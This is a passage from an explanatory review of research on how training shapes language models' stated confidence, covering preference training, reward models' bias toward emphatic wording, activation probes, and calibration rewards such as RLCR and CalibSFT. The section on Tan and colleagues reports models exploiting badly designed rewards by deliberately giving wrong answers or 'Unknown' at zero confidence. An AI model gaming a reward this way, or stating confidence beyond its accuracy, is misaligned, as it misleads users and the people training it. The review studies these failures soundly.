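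Neither study shows that RLHF improves calibration. Tian and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version and found that the chat version's token probabilities were generally worse calibrated. Neither study isolates the effect of human preferences either, because the tuned models had also been through SFT and other training. Isolating it would require comparing the confidence stated by an SFT model with that stated by an RLHF model trained from it, using the same prompts.

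### An answer shown as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a chatbot is more confident in an answer because the conversation presents it as the chatbot's own. To test this, they moved the answer from the model's turn to the user's message. The model's confidence fell by an average of 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. GPT-5.2's confidence also fell, by 8 to 22 points.

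The remedy they propose needs no training:

1. Ask the model the question as usual and keep its answer.
2. Put the question and that answer together in a new user message.
3. Ask how confident the model is that the answer is correct.

On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE from 0.608 to 0.429 with percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 with phrases. The result with phrases is better than the base models' 0.340, but the result with percentages is still worse than their 0.393. The effect varied a lot between models. With percentages, the ECE of Qwen3 30B fell from 0.676 to 0.329, while that of Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 0.414 to 0.394.

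Some of this improvement would come from any change that made the models less confident, since three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong. Saying 25% for every option gives a Brier score of 0.1875 on this test, where lower is better. With the answer shown as the user's, the models averaged 0.181 with phrases, barely better than that, and 0.352 with percentages, much worse.

The gains were smaller on questions without answer options. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE by 0.06 to 0.18 on an open-ended version of MMLU, depending on how the team measured confidence, and by 0.08 to 0.14 on GSM8K. The change is easy for a developer to try, but worth testing on the model and questions at hand.

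The effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call "ownership bias" may not come entirely from whose turn the answer is in, because their two prompts also differ in wording. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Still, an older result from Tian and colleagues fits the ownership explanation. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's ECE with one guess was 0.234 when it gave its answer and confidence together, but 0.340 when it gave its confidence in reply to a follow-up message. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

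The effect doesn't necessarily contradict sycophancy, which should make a model more confident in a user's answer. The user in this experiment doesn't claim to believe the answer or seem to want agreement. A model could easily be too confident in its own answers and still give way when a user insists on a different one.

### Hedging that nobody asked for

Most users never ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so the wording of its answers matters more to them. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models from 2023 on 284 MMLU questions. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When the prompt asked for one, the share rose to 65%, and the models used emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" more often than hedges such as "I think". Across all the prompts, emphatic answers were right more often than hedged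 ones (53% versus 32%), but not often enough to justify a phrase like "I'm certain".

The researchers then tested how people respond to these phrases in a game about obscure capital cities. Twenty-five participants saw only the opening words of an AI agent's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the agent about 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain (such as "The answer is"), and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. A chatbot that never hedges therefore sounds confident in every answer, even if it never claims to be certain.

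In a longer version, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. For one group, the agent gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and after that its wording matched its accuracy. This group made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% for another group that saw five hedged answers that turned out to be right. An agent's misplaced confidence seems to do more lasting damage to people's judgement than its misplaced doubt, although each group had only 25 people and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

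Some evidence suggests that this emphatic style comes from RLHF in particular. In a comparison of a base model, an SFT model and an RLHF model from the GPT-3 family, only the RLHF model used emphatic phrases more often than it hedged. OpenAI released these as separate models, so they may differ in more than the training stage. Llama 2 also shifted from hedging to emphasis between its base and chat versions, but the chat version had both SFT and RLHF, so either could have caused the shift.

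A reward model could easily produce this change. An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored openings such as "I think it's" as responses to questions about capital cities. On average, it gave plain openings 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual pairwise formula, those gaps imply that people would choose a plain opening over a hedged one more than 99% of the time, and an emphatic one over a hedged one about 94% of the time.

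The preferences in the reward model's training data were much weaker. Hedges appeared in 4.5% of the preferred answers and 5.0% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, so labelers mildly disliked hedging and didn't favour emphasis. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so not all of these labels record a person's choice.

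The reward model may have exaggerated the bias, as other reward models did with lists and bold text. But the test used only the openings of answers, while the model was trained on complete ones, so the gap might be smaller for full answers. Hedged answers may also have lost some comparisons because they were worse. Reward models also tend to give higher rewards to answers that state high confidence scores, whether or not the answers are right, and some newer training methods try to correct this.

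### Stated confidence inside the model

Researchers have started to look in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for the source of the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its success rate on that question. They then trained a linear predictor, called a probe, to estimate that rate from the activations just before the model started to answer.

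For the Qwen base model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence. A separate probe could predict the model's stated confidence. Each probe reads one direction in activation space, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (identical directions would score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). The information that best predicted accuracy was therefore largely unrelated to the model's stated confidence.

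Miao and Ungar's result makes it less likely that a model's stated confidence is poor simply because the model contains no useful information about its accuracy. They conclude that models know when they are likely to be wrong and fail to express it, but the claim that models know this is too strong. A trained probe can pick up features of a question that go with difficulty, such as its topic or length, even if the model doesn't treat those features as signs that it may be wrong.

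They also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When the prompt requested only a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it requested both a rating and a solution to the problem, the similarity was as low as −0.63, so higher stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. The two figures come from different layers of the model. The effect's name is misleading because the rating comes before the solution in the second prompt, and the activations come from before the model has written anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered. Something about the combined request must have caused the reversal.

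Miao and Ungar used the probe to correct the confidence the models state. For each question, they took the probe's estimate of accuracy and pushed the model's activations along the confidence direction until the stated confidence was likely to match that estimate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this cut the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The calibration comes from the probe, so a developer with a good probe could show its estimate to the user instead.

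The paper's most relevant finding for post-training is that confidence directions from base models also work in the tuned versions. Tuned Llama's stated confidence averaged 88%. Pushing its activations one way along the base model's direction lowered this to 11%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 96%. Post-training therefore left this part of the mechanism at least partly in place and may mainly have changed how strongly the model uses it. The exact figures need an independent check, since the average for base Llama on MMLU with no push is 48.5% in one of the paper's tables and 18.7% in another.

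*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. The experiments used tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Where a model had been confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged and compared the activations. They concentrated on cases where the correct answer made the model less confident. These cases suggest that the rating partly reflects which answer the model favours rather than whether the answer is right.

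Removing a small set of the model's internal connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of its internal preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions. Adjusting ten of them lowered Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama, replacing the components' activations with an average lowered ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

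Llama's near-perfect ECE doesn't mean that its ratings became informative. Its Brier score was still 0.161, about what a model that was right 20% of the time would get by always stating 20% confidence. Zhao and colleagues may have found a reliable way to lower stated confidence, which is easier than making it match whether each answer is correct. They also didn't examine base models, so their study doesn't show whether preference training created these components or strengthened existing ones.

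### How reliable recent models are

Tests of recent assistants usually have no base or SFT version for comparison, so they measure how far users can trust stated confidence but not how RLHF changed it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard sets of questions, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, but underconfident on easy ones. The average gap of 9 points therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions.

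To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, they stated 34% on average, while the true probability from life tables was about 10%.

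Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150, although their guesses were only slightly better. Reinforcement learning on checked answers may have helped, but the two groups also differ in developer, size and age. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, so raising the effort from low to standard improved the result, but raising it further did not.

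The full benchmark has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. Of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The one person who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

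Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than 0.1875. For example, a model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% confidence would score 0.21.

Stated confidence can also be uninformative on unusual tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) had models match short texts to their writers' ages. Stated confidence failed to track correctness in five of six models, though the test used only three texts. Confidence was more informative on a much harder task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling,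 and state a probability for each. The model then attempted 87 of them. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, where chance is 0.5, which is a fair result given that the list excluded every problem it had rated below 50%.

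## Rewards that make stated confidence match accuracy

Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower than unhedged ones, so training a language model to score well with them could teach it to sound more confident than it should. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with numerical confidence scores and proposed two ways to correct the reward. Later work mostly replaces the reward model with scoring rules from forecasting, which give the highest reward on average when stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

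### Identical answers with different confidence

Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3. The prompt explained the scale. They then compared rewards from ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tülu 2 7B, a DPO model whose log ratio can serve as a reward.

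When the same answer appeared once with a high score and once with a low one, both models consistently preferred the version with the high score. This preference is harmless for the better answer of each pair, but the models also showed it for the worse one. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

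Preference data rarely contains scores like these, so the reward models cannot have learned directly from people's choices to reward a 9. They may have generalized from a learned preference for assured wording, or they may treat any high number near an answer as a sign of quality. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues call their first remedy PPO-M. It gives an existing reward model some extra training on preference pairs with confidence scores attached. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

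$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w, \text{high}) - r(y_w, \text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_l, \text{low}) - r(y_l, \text{high})\big)$$

Each term in the reward model's loss compares two versions of the same answer, one with high stated confidence and one with low. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence version higher if the answer was preferred in the training data, and the low-confidence version higher if it was rejected. Ordinary PPO then uses the corrected reward model. On answers without confidence scores, the reward model still distinguished good answers from bad ones about as well as before.

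PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, so the reward model cannot be swayed by it, and gets a score $\hat r$ for the rest. The reward is then

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores. Suppose an answer scores 1 when the average is 2. With a stated confidence of 0.9, the reward is $1 + 2(-1)(0.4) = 0.2$. With a confidence of 0.1, it is 1.8. For an answer that scores 3, the same two confidences earn 3.8 and 2.2.

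The formula pushes confidence in the right direction but not toward the correct value. The reward is linear in $s$, so the best confidence for any answer is either 0 or 1, and a model that is 70% sure never gains by saying 70%. At zero confidence, the answer's score cancels out, and the reward equals the running average however bad the answer is. PPO-M has a similar limit because its reward model learns only whether high or low confidence suits an answer.

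### What happened to calibration

The team trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts, starting from SFT models. Their results therefore compare an SFT model with a preference-trained model made from it, which most studies of stated confidence don't do. The table gives the ECE for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first, with accuracy in brackets. For the third column of results, the team added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts but used the uncorrected reward model.

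| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 (12%) | 0.884 (11%) | 0.895 (10%) | 0.839 (12%) | 0.803 (10%) |
| SciQ | 0.093 (87%) | 0.068 (91%) | 0.096 (90%) | 0.027 (90%) | 0.032 (91%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 (72%) | 0.173 (76%) | 0.222 (77%) | 0.121 (77%) | 0.046 (77%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 (41%) | 0.425 (47%) | 0.548 (44%) | 0.399 (47%) | 0.349 (45%) |
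| Object counting | 0.505 (48%) | 0.508 (49%) | 0.497 (50%) | 0.479 (51%) | 0.441 (51%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 (48%) | 0.408 (50%) | 0.495 (50%) | 0.385 (50%) | 0.332 (48%) |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO led to a higher ECE than SFT, but in this table the ECE fell on four of the six tests. It fell because the model became more accurate, not because it was less confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. With PPO, that sum rose on all six tests, from 0.966 to 0.979 on SciQ and by up to 0.017 on the other five.

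The results with reasoning on GSM8K are the clearest case. PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and cut the ECE from 0.437 to 0.257, but adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 99% both before and after. The model's AUROC was 0.51 before and 0.52 after, so its stated confidence barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The same arithmetic suggests that ordinary PPO added little overconfidence here, since the SFT model's confidence was already 87–99%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite the reward model's bias as a cause of overconfidence after training, but it cannot be the whole cause. The bias has a strong effect when training prompts ask for confidence. In the column with confidence prompts, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test, so the model must have claimed near certainty almost every time. PPO-M used the same kind of prompts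 with the corrected reward model and had a lower ECE on all six tests, which is the paper's best evidence that the reward model's bias matters.

The corrections lowered the models' stated confidence but did little to make it higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Averaged over the six tests, AUROC was 0.545 after PPO, 0.556 after PPO-M and 0.542 after PPO-C, where 0.5 is chance. A user would see less exaggerated numbers but could hardly use them to decide which answers to check.

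The corrections did little harm to general chat performance. On MT-Bench, Llama scored 7.34 out of 10 after SFT, 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, it scored 14.6 after PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to DPO and used the combined loss to train a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO. When the model answered without reasoning, its ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Further ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 0.212, nearly half of that drop. SciQ was an exception, where ECE rose slightly with the combined loss, from 0.085 to 0.097. Average AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609 with the combined loss but was 0.541 after further ordinary DPO, so the combined loss made confidence somewhat more informative as well as lower.

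### Paying for the right probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring a forecast so that the forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it in a method called RLCR, which stands for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

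$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average squared error is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. Subtracting it from the average value of $z$, which is $p$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

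For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 1.0 earns $0.49 - 0.09 = 0.40$, and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. The model also has no reason to choose worse answers, because with honest confidence the average reward is $p^2$, so an answer with a better chance of being right always earns more.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, without SFT or a KL penalty. One experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The team removed one or both of these from two-thirds of the 20,000 training examples, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. A program checked whether the answer matched the reference exactly. The comparison model's only reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last three columns average six other sets of questions, on trivia, mathematics,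 common sense and science.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

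The abstract says that ordinary reinforcement learning "hurts calibration", which is true on the other tests, but on HotpotQA the right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. As with Leng and colleagues' PPO models, ECE fell because accuracy improved. This model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00 on both sets of tests, and its AUROC was exactly at chance, so its stated confidence seems to have been 100% nearly every time.

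RLCR did much better than this on both measures, and its AUROC shows that the improvement did not come only from stating lower confidence. It lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. Outside the training domain, its ECE of 0.21 is still poor, though it is about half the base model's.

The harder comparison for RLCR is with the classifier, a second model of the same size that the team trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The classifier nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but generalized less well to other tests. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the classifier did better within the training domain. Both approaches had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. RLCR may still be more practical, because the classifier requires running a second large model alongside the first.

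The reward explains most of the gain, and the written analysis of uncertainty explains only a small part. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output fell from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR also made confidence more consistent across answers. If a model gives several different answers to a question with one right answer, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. With RLCR, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On other tests they often exceeded 100%, although by less than with the right-or-wrong reward. Weighting sampled answers by their stated confidence also gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote.

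### Rewards for guessing and rewards for giving up

A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right therefore scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by declining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that such grading encourages models to make things up. It considers a scheme in which a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ for a chosen threshold $t$. Answering then scores higher on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2.

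Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect this scheme to rewards such as RLCR. Imagine that the model's stated confidence $c$ is entered in every one of these tests at once, from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, and counts as an answer wherever $t$ is below $c$. Different weights on the thresholds produce different rewards. With a weight of $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

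$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

and a wrong one loses $\int_0^c 2t\,dt = c^2$. These are exactly the RLCR rewards.

Tan and colleagues also worked out when a model can gain by answering badly on purpose. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A reward that offers no such gain must meet three conditions:

1. Raising the stated confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one.
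2. The two slopes balance, so that $f'(c)/(1-c) = -g'(c)/c$. This makes honest confidence the best choice.
3. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

RLCR only just meets the last condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubles the weight on the squared error, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. The best average reward for an honest attempt becomes $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. On those questions, the model earns more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

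The team tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. The table gives accuracy after training with five rewards. The version of HotpotQA used here is missing two randomly chosen source paragraphs.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with the squared error doubled | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
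| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the squared error alone, the model stopped giving right answers, because a wrong answer at zero confidence already earns the maximum reward. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalties can grow without limit, so no fixed bonus for a right answer can always outweigh them. With the doubled error, the losses on HotpotQA were proportionally larger on hard questions, as the theory predicts. The theory does not predict two other results in the table, where the model abandoned DeepMath problems that it would usually solve and kept trying on hard BigMath problems.

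In some of these failures, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That could be the best response to a question whose sources are missing. But a model that answered every DeepMath problem this way would be useless, even though its measured calibration would be excellent.

Rewards that met the three conditions did not always preserve accuracy either. Tan and colleagues designed a family of rewards that meet them but penalize overstated and understated confidence unequally, so a developer can choose which error a model is more likely to make. The models' confidence mostly shifted as intended. However, with the reward that penalizes overstatement most heavily, accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%, 20 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward.

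### When a model never says 40%

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already sometimes produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

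This slows learning. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model outputs a confidence of either 95% or 40%. Training pushes the model towards 40% with a strength proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is how often the model already outputs 40%. If it does so one time in a hundred, the push is about 25 times weaker than if it does so half the time. At the one-in-a-hundred rate, about 85% of groups of 16 sampled answers would not include the 40% figure.

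When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model moved between a few high confidence values to match its average accuracy and did not learn to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

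1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3.
3. The team draws equal numbers of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
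4. The model learns to state the target confidence on every answer, but it learns the reasoning only from right answers, so it does not imitate its own mistakes.

The average target in the example is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, which equals the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the targets do not distort the best confidence for a question. The proof does not cover the third step, which changes how often each kind of answer appears. However, they report that calibration stayed about the same in a separate check.

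They report that starting with CalibSFT lowered calibration error, improved AUROC and kept accuracy about level across 16 question sets and five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR. Damani and colleagues had tried a much smaller warm-up of 500 examples before training on mathematics. This warm-up gave their best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. A warm-up can therefore reduce accuracy, and CalibSFT may avoid this by separating confidence from reasoning.

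### Imitation and reward optimization

The RLCR results also qualify the argument of Xie and colleagues, who attribute the better calibration they found after SFT to the SFT objective. They call the sharpening caused by reinforcement learning "fundamentally at odds" with calibrated confidence and recommend a light round of SFT afterwards.

Their argument is sound for rewards that depend only on whether the answer is correct. But RLCR also optimizes a reward, and it improved calibration because that reward depends on the confidence the model states. The two studies also measured different things, since Xie and colleagues used token probabilities and RLCR trains stated confidence.

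When a model learns to judge its own answers, SFT on "Yes" and "No" labels works for much the same reason as RLCR, since the SFT loss is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to those two tokens. The rule's unlimited penalties are not a problem here because the answer is already fixed, so the model cannot avoid them by choosing a worse one. Rewarding Doubt, a method that Wang and colleagues include in their tests, avoids the same problem in reinforcement learning by freezing a trained model's reasoning and adjusting only its confidence. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a reward of this type, which it describes as a bet on the answer, to an agent that makes clinical decisions.

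The source of the examples matters for SFT as well. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the published solutions to GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used the model's own correct solutions, it rose to 94.6%.

### Preferences or an answer key

Of these methods, only PPO-M, PPO-C and the DPO version of PPO-M learn from preferences. Leng and colleagues present them as corrections to RLHF, although public preference data of the kind they used often includes choices made by models. RLCR, CalibSFT, Tan and colleagues' rewards and Xie and colleagues' SFT all depend on reference answers, so their success doesn't show that human feedback improves calibration.

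What a model's stated confidence means depends on the training signal. With preference data, a developer can train on any request, including advice and writing, but the model learns to be confident in answers that people would prefer. If raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to score that answer higher when it is stated with high confidence. Using reference answers avoids this problem, but only some questions have them. The tests of RLCR outside its training domain also used questions with known answers, so they do not show whether the model's confidence would be reliable when a user asks for advice.

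These experiments trained small open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues have published their models and code, so others can check the results. The studies do not show whether any company uses such rewards in the assistants it releases.
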